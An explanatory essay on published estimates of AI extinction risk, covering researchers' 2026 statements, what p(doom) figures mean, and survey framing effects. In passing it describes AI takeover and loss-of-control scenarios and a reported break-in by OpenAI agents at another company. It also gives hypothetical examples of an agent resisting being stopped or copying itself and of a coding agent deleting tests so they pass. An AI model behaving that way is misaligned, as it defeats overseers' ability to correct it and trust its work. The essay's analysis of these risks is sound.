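# Estimates of extinction risk from AI, and the argument that humans cannot control something more intelligent than themselves

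## What are researchers estimating, and what do they claim about intelligence and control?

Extinction risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI systems, or people who use them, will kill every human being. This has never happened, so there is no past rate on which to base an estimate. Many AI researchers still give a probability, and their figures range from almost zero to almost one. One argument behind the high figures is that humans dominate other animals because of what human brains can do, so people who build machines more intelligent than themselves should not expect to stay in control of them. As early as 1951, Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, wrote that people should expect intelligent machines to take control at some stage.

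Both the numbers and the argument reached a very large public in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He had spent three years on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast quantities of data, first at its rival OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote on X that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He gave no probability. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press report in Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Coxon objected that the companies' safety work is too weak for the competitive pressure around it, and that private companies should not be deciding alone whether to build such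 systems. He did not call the safety work fake, as Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

The number came from Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, or research on steering and controlling future AI systems. Mint's *How would AI actually kill us all?* reports that he replied within minutes that Coxon was correct and that the fear was sincere. He put the chance of AI killing everyone at ">10% within the next decade". TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026), which has the fullest text of the posts, shows that he gave the estimate as his personal view and rated the risk from present models as low. He was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors with little human help. He added that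 Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning such a system and was not clearly on track to have one.

Two news summaries made small errors that changed the claim. The summary box in The Korea Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) presented the figure as Anthropic's own estimate, though Financial Express explicitly said it was not. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* changed "the next decade" to "this decade", which shortens the period from ten years to about four.

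The next day, on the BBC programme Newsnight, the presenter Victoria Derbyshire asked Geoffrey Hinton whether he too would put the risk of AI wiping out humanity in the next ten years above 10%. Hinton won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on machine learning and has warned about AI since he left Google in 2023. NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026) quotes him as saying that "nobody knows how to estimate it", but that 10% seemed to him "not an unreasonable estimate". NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* reports that he said a figure as low as 1% would be "very foolish". He said the risk is hard to estimate because humans have never created beings that may soon be smarter than themselves. He also said that his own time window, at first 30 to 50 years, had shrunk to perhaps ten or less, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听*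 (2026). That article credits the 10% figure to Coxon.

This exchange involves two disputes. The first is about what a figure like 10% means when the person who finds it reasonable also says that nobody can estimate it. The second is about whether greater intelligence alone would be enough for machines to defeat human control. Someone can have a firm view on one and none on the other, but the two are connected because the percentage a person gives depends partly on what they believe about control.

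### What might happen to humanity

*Extinction* means the death of every human being. An engineered virus that spared only a few thousand people, on remote islands and in submarines, would be the worst event in history, but it would not count as extinction. Hubinger's post and Derbyshire's question were both about extinction.

*Disempowerment* means that humanity survives but permanently loses the ability to decide its own future. For example, people might live long, comfortable lives while AI systems run every firm, army and ministry, and no vote or strike can change what those systems do. This could happen gradually, without any attack. David Krueger, who heads Evitable, a nonprofit concerned with AI's risks to society, told the Los Angeles Times that as AI automates more of the economy, "we are handing over more and more power to it".

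*Existential catastrophe* is the broadest of these terms. It covers extinction and any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, including disempowerment. A worldwide dictatorship that used AI surveillance to make itself impossible to overthrow would also count, even though humanity would survive and some humans would still be in control.

People switch between these terms without noticing. Samuel Marks, who leads work at Anthropic on supervising advanced models, backed Coxon on the same evening as Hubinger, but he wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", which is closer to existential catastrophe. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quoted Paul Christiano, a co-author of an influential 2016 paper on AI safety, as seeing "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near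 term". This is alarming, but the quoted words are about losing control and don't mention anyone dying.

### Control, and what intelligence has to do with it

*Control* is the ability to direct, correct and stop a system, even if it resists. If a software agent starts deleting the wrong files, the company has control if an employee can stop the agent and correct it even when it tries to keep going. If the employee can stop it only when it does not resist, the company is relying on the agent's good behavior and does not have control.

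*Loss of control* is a state in which humans can no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems and cannot regain that ability. An example would be an AI system that had copied itself onto machines in a hundred countries and that nobody could find or shut down. Newspapers use the phrase more loosely. The Los Angeles Times reported a sharp rise in "loss-of-control incidents" in 2026, the best known being the summer's break-in by about 700 OpenAI agents at another company. This was a serious lapse, but it didn't meet the stricter definition because humans regained control. Fortune reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their evaluations and added monitoring after such incidents.

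People could lose control of an AI system without dying, and Coxon gives different dates for the two. He told the Wall Street Journal that "by the end of next year things could be out of control already", a remark that Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Exec Admits ‘We Do Not Yet Have A Plan’* repeats, while his warning about everyone's death was for the end of the decade. So on his account, humans could be alive but no longer in charge for some years, a condition called disempowerment if it is permanent.

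AI may also kill people while it remains under full human control. For example, an obedient system could design a lethal virus for a terrorist group that asks for one. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, lists two broad paths to catastrophe, people weaponizing powerful AI and people losing control of it. The two paths need different remedies, because better off switches would not stop the terrorists and screening customers would not help with a system that escapes from its developer. The forum post *varieties of doom* objects to the single word "doom" for this reason, arguing that people who lump the outcomes together also lump the threats together.

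*Alignment* is the property that an AI system pursues what its developers or users intend. When asked to make a program pass its tests, an aligned coding agent fixes the program, while a misaligned one might delete the tests. Alignment matters most where control is weakest, since people have less need to overpower a system that is already trying to do what they want. It doesn't prevent misuse, because the terrorists' system was doing what its users intended. Marks thinks current methods are weak even at aligning AI systems, and wrote that they can only "nudge AIs towards better behavior".

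A *superintelligence* is an AI system that far outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A single system that was far better than the best virologists, programmers, generals and negotiators at their own jobs would qualify, but not a chess program that beats every grandmaster, which excels at only one task.

The dispute is over whether humans would lose control of a superintelligence because of its intelligence alone. Hinton's claim on Newsnight was more careful than that, although he is often taken to think so and likes to ask for examples of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. He said there were "countless other ways it could get rid of us if it wanted to", and that the task is "to figure out how to design it so that it won't want to". Intelligence might give a superintelligence the ability to get rid of humans, but in his account the motive depends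 on its design, which is why he can be frightened of the technology and still think something can be done.

The optimists in the Los Angeles Times doubt that AI would have the ability. They say that even the strongest future AI would need humans to build and operate things in the physical world, which would make the most dangerous attempts easy to stop. Hinton answers that an AI system could cause devastation without acting in the physical world, because it could cause "complete chaos just by talking to people". This disagreement seems central, because AI's need for human help protects people a good deal if they can reliably refuse, but not at all if AI can get things built by persuading them.

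The psychologist Steven Pinker objects to an earlier step, which treats intelligence as a quantity of power that one can extrapolate from animals to humans to machines. He thinks any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, the blogger Scott Alexander replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the plain sense of the word, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that at some point they will pass humans. He says his argument depends on nothing more. This fairly answers the complaint that the comparison makes no sense, but it doesn't show that humans couldn't control a system more intelligent than they are, which requires a separate argument.

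### What the percentage expresses

A *subjective probability* is a number for how strongly a person believes something, whereas a frequency comes from counting, as when an insurer reports that 2% of drivers had an accident last year. A juror who is 80% sure that the defendant is guilty is giving a subjective probability, because there is no set of identical trials to count. Hubinger's figure is also a subjective probability. It means he considers human extinction by 2036 somewhat more likely than drawing the one red ball from a bag of ten.

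Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argues that people in Hubinger's position should not share such numbers publicly. He says the public takes "10%" from an alignment science lead as an expert estimate, even though nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no established field has a record of predicting one. He is right about the evidence, and Hinton more or less agrees with him. Hinton told CNN in August that people who give such probabilities are "just giving you their gut feeling" (quoted by Scribner). It is less clear that they should therefore stay silent. The usual alternative is a phrase like Christiano's "meaningful risk", which could mean 1% or 50% and is therefore much harder for a critic to dispute.

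Hinton says nobody can estimate the risk, and he also calls 1% foolish. These views are consistent, because anyone who says 1% is claiming to be 99% sure of survival, which takes knowledge he thinks nobody has. The same ignorance should count against figures close to 100%. In an October 2026 interview, retold by the Chinese site DoNews in *辛顿回怼黄仁勋：AI灭绝人类的概率，是10%到20%*, Hinton said he wasn't making a prediction. He wanted to convey that the danger was real and serious, and he compared it to a car with a 10% chance of rolling over, which nobody would get into. He is using the number as a warning, so it hardly matters whether the true figure is 7% or 15%.

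A *conditional probability* is the probability of one event assuming that another happens. A given person's chance of drowning this year is tiny, but it is large if they fall off a ship in mid-ocean. Some of the most frightening claims about AI are conditional in this way. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI alignment, was asked on the podcast Clearer Thinking whether superhuman AI would kill everyone. He said yes, if people build it with anything like modern methods and the present understanding of AI. His answer did not include an estimate of how likely they are to do so.

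Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, relied on the same distinction when CNN asked him for his own number. He declined to give one because he thought a fixed percentage would make the matter sound like "a roll of the dice". He said the chance of disaster is very low if the industry and governments take the right path, but could be even higher than the figure under discussion if they take the wrong one (IBTimes Australia, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI*). Amodei could still reach a single figure by estimating how likely each path is, but his point is that such a figure would obscure the fact that people have some say over which path they take.

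Conditional probabilities also show how a belief about control enters an estimate like Hubinger's. For any fixed period, such as the next ten years:

P(extinction) = P(superintelligence) × P(loss of control, given superintelligence) × P(extinction, given both) + P(extinction by any other route)

The last term includes misuse and loss of control to a weaker system. This example sets it to zero for simplicity and uses numbers invented for illustration. With a 50% chance of superintelligence, a 40% chance that humans then lose control of it, and a 50% chance that this kills everyone, the risk of extinction is 10%. Someone who accepts the other two numbers but puts the chance of losing control at 90% gets 22.5%, while someone who puts it at 2% gets 0.5%.

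Many people who argue about the total are arguing about one of its factors. Amjad Masad, who runs the software company Replit, expects bottlenecks on intelligence that "will take years to solve" (quoted in Mint's *Anthropic's warnings of a possible AI doom scenario are out of whack*), which is a reason to lower the first factor. People who trust human hands and off switches to keep AI under control lower the second. Inside knowledge helps more with some factors than with others. In *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) called the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise" but thought it reckless to ignore them, because the people who give them see models that the public has not seen. Those people probably know more than outsiders about how soon superintelligence might arrive, but it's harder to see how they could know much more about whether humans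 would keep control of it, since no one has built it.

Hubinger published only his overall estimate of 10%. Someone could also reach 10% if they were certain that humans would lose control of any superintelligence, but gave it a 20% chance of arriving within the decade and a 50% chance of then killing everyone. So people with the same estimate can hold completely different views about whether humans could control a superintelligence.

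## Do the published percentages refer to the same event?

Numbers like Hubinger's are informally called *p(doom)*, a person's probability that AI ends in catastrophe. The programmer Tim Tyler was probably the first to write the term, in a 2009 comment on the forum LessWrong, and it spread to the wider public in 2023 after OpenAI released GPT-4. Public lists of these numbers run from 0%, for the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, to 99.999999%, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, is close to the bottom at under 0.01%. The lists print the numbers in one column, but some speakers meant extinction, others meant a takeover or just a very bad outcome, and many never said by when.

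### What a number has to fix

To compare two estimates, a reader needs to know what outcome each one covers, which causes it includes, what deadline it uses, whether it assumes that someone builds superintelligence, what it assumes people will do about the danger, and whether the speaker has adjusted it toward other people's views.

People who expect the same outcome can give very different percentages if they define doom differently. A reader's comment under King (2024), *Stop talking about p(doom)*, imagines Alice, who says 90% because she expects humanity to lose power to AI. Bob expects this too, but he says 5% because he doesn't count it as doom. He sees no reason why AI would then kill everyone, and he thinks the loss of power is worth accepting. Alice wrongly concludes that Bob expects humans to stay in charge. They disagree about whether disempowerment is acceptable, but they haven't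 discovered this because their percentages refer to different outcomes.

The same group can also give very different numbers for different outcomes. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) describes a study in which a panel of experienced forecasters and other experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity at 2.1%, and the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.38%. Even Hubinger's wording is slightly ambiguous. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* quotes his post as saying that AI "could kill all humans" and then that "it is >10% within the next decade". Nearly everybody has read this as the chance that AI kills everyone, which is probably what he meant, but taken literally it might be the chance that AI becomes able to do so.

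The published percentages differ in which causes they count. An estimate of the danger from AI in general includes a terrorist attack using an AI that obeys its users, but an estimate of the danger from misaligned AI does not. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton, counted both misalignment and misuse in his July 2023 estimate. He started from a 50% chance of human-level AI within a decade and a better than even chance that AI systems, or people using them, would turn the technology against humanity on a large scale. He ended at about a 20% chance that it "turns out catastrophic". Multiplying the two starting probabilities gives more than 25%, so he presumably allowed for attacks that fail or rounded loosely.

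Retellings of these forecasts distort the deadlines most. The Irish Times column on whether there is any point in paying into a pension changed Hubinger's "within the next decade" to "by 2030" and credited the forecast to the "whistleblower". The mix-up probably came from Coxon, who had written of "the end of the decade" the same day. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* prints both phrases a few lines apart without noting that they differ by about six years.

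Reports of an estimate can also add or drop conditions. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, reported Hubinger's figure as the risk "without proper safeguards". Hubinger's post has no such condition. Adding one changes his view, because someone who puts the risk at 10% without safeguards would put the overall risk lower if they thought people might install them. Other reports drop a condition that the speaker stated. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote a book with Soares called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. As International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* remarks, the title is the argument, and it starts with "if". Public lists still put him at over 95%, next to people who gave unconditional figures.

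Geoffrey Irving's estimate is harder to classify. Irving was chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, and now holds the same post at Resolution, a nonprofit working on alignment. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that AI systems more intelligent than humans will kill everyone at about 50%. Some summaries list this as conditional on someone creating superintelligence, though his own sentence doesn't state that condition. The distinction makes little difference in his case, because he told the interviewer Tom Reed in June 2026 that he expected superintelligence in roughly two to three years. If someone is 95% sure that superintelligence will be created, a 50% conditional estimate becomes 47.5% without the condition. Irving also says that human actions over the next two to ten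 years will determine the outcome, but this range refers to when people will make the decisions and is not a forecast of when the deaths would occur.

Estimates also depend on how the forecaster expects people to respond. In September 2026, the pseudonymous developer of the voice-synthesis site 15.ai put the chance of extinction by 2100 below 1%, reasoning that humanity will always find ways to intervene. A reader commenting on Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* argues that some low forecasts probably rest on the assumption that governments will ban or restrict the technology, so it makes no sense to cite them as proof that governments needn't act. The same goes for high forecasts based on the assumption that nobody will act. On 23 October 2026, Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance that AI kills humanity within ten years at one in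 three and added, "It depends on what we do next" (EconoTimes, *Alex Turner Puts AI’s 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity*, 2026). His estimate must average over what people might do next, unless he assumed they would carry on as now.

### Own impression and adjusted estimate

In June 2024, Hinton gave two estimates of the same risk while taking questions at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do. His own impression was that the risk was above 50%, but many people he respected thought it was lower, and after accounting for their opinions he put it at 10 to 20%.

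A researcher can honestly report either number, but the two have different uses. Someone deciding what to do should generally use an adjusted estimate, because disagreement from well-informed colleagues is some evidence that one's own reading of the arguments is wrong. Someone pooling a group's opinions needs the unadjusted estimates. Suppose three researchers, working alone, reach 50%, 10% and 6%, which average 22%. If the first hears the other two and moves to 22% before anyone collects the answers, the average becomes (22 + 10 + 6) / 3, or about 12.7%. The group looks much less worried, although nobody has learned anything new about AI, because the two lower opinions have been counted twice.

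Researchers in this field probably often move their estimates up or down toward those of others, since they know one another and one another's numbers. Few of them say whether the estimate they give has been adjusted in this way. When Hubinger wrote "I personally think", he made clear that he wasn't speaking for Anthropic, but he may still have moved his personal view toward those of his colleagues.

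Glavred's *Угроза полного уничтожения человечества*, a Russian-language report based on the British Express, says that Irving had thought about the question for years and settled on "10 to 90%", with no confidence that he could place the risk more exactly within that range. He then decided that the honest thing was to take the middle, 50%. He doesn't expect the figure to leave that range until humanity has either survived or not. The middle is an easy choice for him because his range is symmetrical. For a person whose range was 1 to 50%, the ordinary midpoint would be 25.5%, while the geometric mean, which treats a doubling of the risk as an equal step anywhere in the range, would be about 7%. Irving's 50% therefore reflects how little he thinks anyone can know, rather than the result of a calculation.

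### The statements side by side

The table sorts nine statements by these points, newest first. "Old" marks a figure from 2024 or earlier.

| Speaker and date | Figure | Outcome and cause | Deadline | Condition or assumed response | Own or adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Turner, October 2026 | One in three | AI kills humanity | 10 years | "Depends on what we do next" | Unclear |
| Irving, October 2026 | About 50% | Everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI | None for the deaths | No "if"; human actions decide | Middle of his own 10–90% range |
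| Evan Hubinger, September 2026 | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | 10 years | None | "Personally"; otherwise unclear |
| Dario Amodei, September 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None | None | Unclear |
| Geoffrey Hinton, June 2024 (old) | 10–20%; over 50% | Existential threat from AI | None | None | Adjusted; own |
| Roman Yampolskiy, 2024 (old) | 99.9% or more | AI ends humanity | 100 years | Unclear | Unclear |
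| Yann LeCun, April 2024 (old) | Under 0.01% | AI wipes out humanity | None | Unclear | Unclear |
| Yoshua Bengio, July 2023 (old) | About 20% | "Catastrophic"; AI or its users | A decade for human-level AI | None | Built from two inputs |
| Paul Christiano, April 2023 (old) | About 20%; 20%; 50% | Most humans die; AI takeover; future irreversibly damaged | For the first and last, 10 years after powerful AI | Someone builds powerful AI | Own |

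Christiano distinguished the events most carefully, giving separate probabilities for several overlapping ones in a post called *My views on "doom"*. He put about 20% on most humans dying within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI. That would include a disaster that spared a few hundred million people, though summaries often list it as extinction. He also put about 20% on an AI takeover, and about 50% on humanity having irreversibly messed up its future in some way. Six days later, a headline in the Independent reported the largest figure as a 50% chance that AI ends in "doom". A reader who took "doom" to mean extinction would have more than doubled Christiano's estimate.

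Hinton has used 10 to 20% to mean more than one thing. In a 2025 television interview, according to Nolan in *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, he gave it as the chance that AI systems "will take over" and called it a "wild guess". In the October 2026 interview in which he talked about the car that might roll over, he gave the same range as the chance of extinction. If he thinks a takeover could leave people alive, the second claim is much more alarming than the first. But he may not distinguish much between the two when he speaks, which would fit his description of the number as a gut feeling.

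Some of the best-known numbers are two or three years old, and several of the people who gave them have not updated them. Christiano wrote of "meaningful risk" in September 2026. Amodei, who had said 25% a year earlier, declined to give CNN any figure. Bengio told Canada's House of Commons in March 2026 that models able to evade human control were "on the horizon", and he has compared the current path to Russian roulette. These statements seem to express at least as much worry as the old numbers, but nobody can convert them into percentages. Comparing Christiano's figures with Hubinger's means comparing a view formed about six weeks after the release of GPT-4 with one formed after the break-ins of summer 2026.

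### One person, five percentages

The formula given earlier multiplies three probabilities: that superintelligence is built by some deadline, that people then lose control of it, and that extinction follows. It then adds the risk from other routes. Changing only the question can therefore change the answer. The formula assumes that loss of control and extinction come soon after superintelligence is built. Otherwise, a superintelligence built in year nine might not kill anyone until year twelve, after a ten-year deadline. People can also divide the path into more steps, as the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith did when he multiplied the probabilities of six.

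Suppose a researcher named Clara gives superintelligence a 50% chance of arriving within 10 years and a 95% chance within 100. She thinks there is a 30% chance that humans lose control of it if it arrives, and a 40% chance that everyone dies if they lose control. She ignores other routes to extinction. Her beliefs stay the same from one interviewer to the next.

| What the interviewer asks | Calculation | Clara's answer |
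|---|---|---|
| How likely is extinction from AI within 10 years? | 0.50 × 0.30 × 0.40 | 6% |
| How likely is it within 100 years? | 0.95 × 0.30 × 0.40 | 11.4% |
| How likely is it if someone builds superintelligence? | 0.30 × 0.40 | 12% |
| How likely are humans to lose control within 100 years? | 0.95 × 0.30 | 28.5% |
| How likely are they to lose control if someone builds superintelligence? | 0.30 | 30% |

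A newspaper could accurately report any of the five figures as Clara's p(doom). She could seem to disagree with herself if two of them were published. She could also seem to agree with a colleague who says 12% and means extinction within ten years, because she might say 12% about a different event, even though his estimate for extinction within ten years is double hers.

Clara simplifies by using the same 30% chance of losing control whether superintelligence comes early or late. An early arrival would leave less time for safety research, so she might instead put the chance at 40% for an arrival within the decade and 20% for a later one. Her ten-year figure would then rise to 8%, while her hundred-year figure would hardly change, at 11.6%.

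The Princeton mathematician Sergiu Klainerman gives no percentage, but his argument bears on the first factor, the chance of superintelligence. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), he accepts that some AI systems already improve parts of themselves. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, rewrites its own coding software and tests the changes. He doubts that these partial forms of self-improvement will add up to a process that keeps accelerating without human help. He compares the problem to building a living cell, where chemists have made many of the components but still can't get them to sustain one another. His argument is a fair reason to lower the estimated chance of a sudden takeoff, but a weaker reason to lower that of superintelligence within a century, because people could also reach it slowly, with human researchers supplying the new ideas.

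Even people who expect a takeover disagree about the last factor. An AI system in full control might leave some humans alive because doing so took almost no resources, or because it had some reason to trade for their survival. One forum writer who finds this plausible puts the chance that "we all die", given a complete takeover by a system with thoroughly alien goals, at only 25 to 50%. Clara's 40% is in that range. Someone who thinks the AI would use every available resource, including the ones people need to live, would put the chance near 100% and would see no need to distinguish losing control from dying.

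The Irish Times reports that Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, wrote in a recent book that predictions about AI catastrophe are "all over the place because we are clueless". Part of the spread arises because people are answering different questions, as Clara's estimates varied fivefold while her beliefs stayed the same. But mismatched questions can't explain the extremes. Yampolskiy's figure is nearly ten thousand times LeCun's. Bringing Clara's hundred-year estimate below 0.01% while keeping her other two factors would require putting the chance of superintelligence this century below 0.1%. LeCun, who said that extinction by AI was less likely than extinction by an asteroid, must put at least one of her factors near zero, while Yampolskiy must put all of them near 100%. Véliz is right to the extent that two informed people can't both be justified in such confidence.

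### From a decade to a century

The simplest way to convert a ten-year figure into one for a lifetime or a century is to assume a constant rate. If the risk is 10% per decade, humanity has a 90% chance of surviving each decade and about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of surviving ten in a row, so the risk over the century is about 65%.

Assuming a constant rate makes sense for earthquakes on a fault that stays the same from decade to decade. It suits AI badly if most of the danger falls around the arrival of superintelligence, because that arrival happens only once. Clara's ten-year risk is 6%, which a constant rate would turn into 46% over a century, but her actual figure for the century is 11.4%. More than half of that risk falls in the first decade because she expects a 50% chance that superintelligence arrives in that decade, and she thinks most of the danger will have passed if humans keep control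 through its arrival.

The error can also make the long-term risk look too low. Someone might agree with Clara about everything except speed, and give superintelligence a 5% chance of arriving within ten years but still 95% within a hundred. His ten-year risk is 0.6%. At a constant rate, that becomes 5.8% over the century, about half of the 11.4% he believes. A low figure for the next decade may therefore come from someone as worried about the century as Clara is.

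A constant rate would be more reasonable for someone who thinks the danger continues after the first superintelligence. People might have to keep control of each stronger generation of systems, or prevent misuse year after year, so every decade would carry some risk. It is unclear from Hubinger's post which view he holds. He tied his worry to superintelligence from recursive self-improvement, which suggests a concentrated danger, and in that case it would be wrong to report that he believes in a 65% risk over the century.

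### Should people drop the term?

King wants people who worry about AI to stop saying "p(doom)", partly because the term is ambiguous. It might refer to AI killing everyone within five or ten years, within eighty to two hundred, or soon after human-level AI arrives. The probabilities of these events differ and rest on different arguments. The podcaster Lex Fridman apparently uses the term for the chance that AI kills humanity at any time in the future.

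King also thinks that quoting a probability persuades nobody. Most people find explicit probabilities odd outside gambling and weather reports, and they find extinction by AI odd too, so a speaker who combines the two makes both easy to dismiss. People who raised the alarm about climate change and nuclear war mostly kept their probability estimates for academic settings. Finally, he says that a high number now marks the speaker as a member of the worried community, which outsiders judge as a single group of "doomers". He advises naming the exact event when talking to people who understand probability, and saying "it's risky" to everyone else.

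Yudkowsky dislikes the term as well. He suggests asking instead, "What is the minimum necessary and sufficient policy that you think would prevent extinction?" This would reveal more about how a person thinks the danger works, but it is much harder to answer. It leaves open whose policy is meant and whether "prevent" means cutting the risk to 10% or to zero. One critic compared it to asking, in 1920, for the minimum policy that would prevent Germany from invading France in the next fifty years. A good answer would need a model of European politics, and two people could agree on the model and still name different policies.

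A more modest proposal is to ask for both the risk if people build superintelligence soon with present techniques and the risk all things considered. The gap between the two numbers would show how much the speaker trusts humanity to wait or to find better methods. However, developers will probably be using new techniques by the time they build superintelligence, so the first number describes a situation that may never arise, and others will quote it as a prediction anyway.

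Some of the term's defenders say the ambiguity is easy to fix by defining the event when asking, for example as "the chance that all of us die within a generation of superintelligence". The mathematician Timothy Gowers does much the same for the related term "x-risk" in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), where he says he will use it only for extinction from AI. He then calculates that if mathematicians could reduce the probability by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million, a thousandth of the world's population. This figure relies on his definition, since it is right only if the outcome is everyone's death. It also requires 0.1% to mean a tenth of a percentage point. If it meant a thousandth of the existing risk, and that risk were 10%, the expected number of lives saved would be about 800,000.

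Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates* and asks every guest for the number, defends even the rough version. He sees little point in arguing about 30% versus 70%, but more than a third of his guests don't accept that the risk lies between 10% and 90%, and he finds that their policy views often follow from this. A debate between the physicist Max Tegmark and the policy writer Dean Ball became much clearer to him once Tegmark had said over 90% and Ball under 0.1%. His argument seems right for differences of that size, since no choice of definition would reconcile them, but it doesn't support comparing Hubinger's 10% with Bengio's 20%.

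Critics answer that two people who exchange percentages may not notice that they are talking about different things, whereas a phrase such as "I'm worried about AI" is obviously vague. They also worry that a probability given on its own sounds like a forecast of something outside human control. Amodei expressed a similar concern when he refused to give CNN a number. This objection has some force against a single overall figure, but less against conditional estimates, which can show how the risk changes with what people do.

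Defining the event seems to solve the problem when two people are talking, but it works less well once the news reports a number. Hubinger named both an outcome and a deadline, and never used the term "p(doom)". But within a day a news site had added a condition about safeguards to his figure, and within two weeks a newspaper had changed his deadline to 2030.

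## How much do survey answers depend on the wording and on who replies?

A survey avoids some of the confusion in public p(doom) lists because the researchers choose which event to ask about. The best-known surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. Katja Grace has led four of them, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. News reports usually reduce the results to one line, such as "AI researchers see a 5% chance of extinction", or 10% since the latest round, although most of the questions behind these numbers covered extinction and severe disempowerment together. In 2023 the median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on which version of the question people got.

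### How AI Impacts runs its surveys

Grace's team surveys people who recently published at leading AI venues, rather than experts chosen by reputation. It searches for their email addresses and writes to them individually. In 2016 and 2022 it used two large machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2022 it wrote to a random half of the people who had published there and got 738 replies. In 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that the team wrote to 20,066 addresses that year, of which 1,607 did not work, and that 2,778 people replied, or 15% of those it could reach.

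They also tested whether payment would raise the response rate. They offered $50, or the same amount as a donation to charity, to a pilot group of 5% of the addresses, and nothing to another 5%. The group offered money replied substantially more often, so the team extended the offer to everyone. Grace explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which she wrote in October 2025 to answer critics, that the invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk.

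The questionnaire was too long for anyone to complete, so most questions went to a random 5 to 50% of the respondents. Only 655 of the 2,778 people answered a question about extinction within a century because the others received a different version. The low number has caused some confusion, since it can look as if the rest refused or gave up. On average, 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it.

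Random assignment also makes the survey an experiment on wording. Chance alone decides who gets which version, so any difference in answers larger than chance would explain is due to the wording. A change in answers caused by how a question is worded or presented is called a *framing effect*.

### The 2023 answers

Each respondent got one of three questions about extinction. All three started "What probability do you put on" and then named a possible cause of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

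Earlier in the survey, almost everyone had also answered a question about how good or bad *high-level machine intelligence*, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, would be for humanity in the long run. They had to assume that it would exist at some point and divide 100% probability among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

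| Question | Words that set it apart | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | "future AI advances" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Control | "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Hundred-year | "future AI advances", with the outcome "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Long-run value | "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

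The answers to the control question are too high relative to those for the general question, which covers every way AI could cause the outcome, including a terrorist's virus, a war fought with AI weapons and a system that nobody can stop. The control question covers only the last of these. One route to an outcome can't be more likely than all the routes together, so the answers to the control question should have been equal or lower. Instead, the median was twice as high, and the mean was 3.2 points higher.

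This difference is unlikely to come from which respondents happened to get which version. The means differ by 3.2 points, which is about 2.7 standard errors given how widely the answers varied, and chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. The 2022 survey showed the same pattern in much smaller groups. The control question had a median of 10% and a mean of 20.5%, while the general question had a median of 5% and a mean of 15.7%.

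No individual respondent was inconsistent, because nobody saw both versions. The most likely explanation is that people judge an event more probable when they can picture how it would happen. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed this in 1983 with a question about floods. People gave a higher probability to a California earthquake causing a flood that drowned more than a thousand people than to a flood that deadly anywhere in North America from any cause. The control question gives researchers a path from today's software to the end of humanity. A researcher who reads "future AI advances" has to think of one, and may write 1% if nothing comes to mind.

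Some hurried respondents may also have misread the control question as "if humans can't control advanced AI, how likely is extinction?" The answer to that question is a conditional probability, which can correctly be higher than the overall risk. The published averages fit either explanation. We can't tell from either one which number is further from the truth, because people who can't think of a path to extinction may underestimate the risk as easily as people who have read a vivid account of one may overestimate it.

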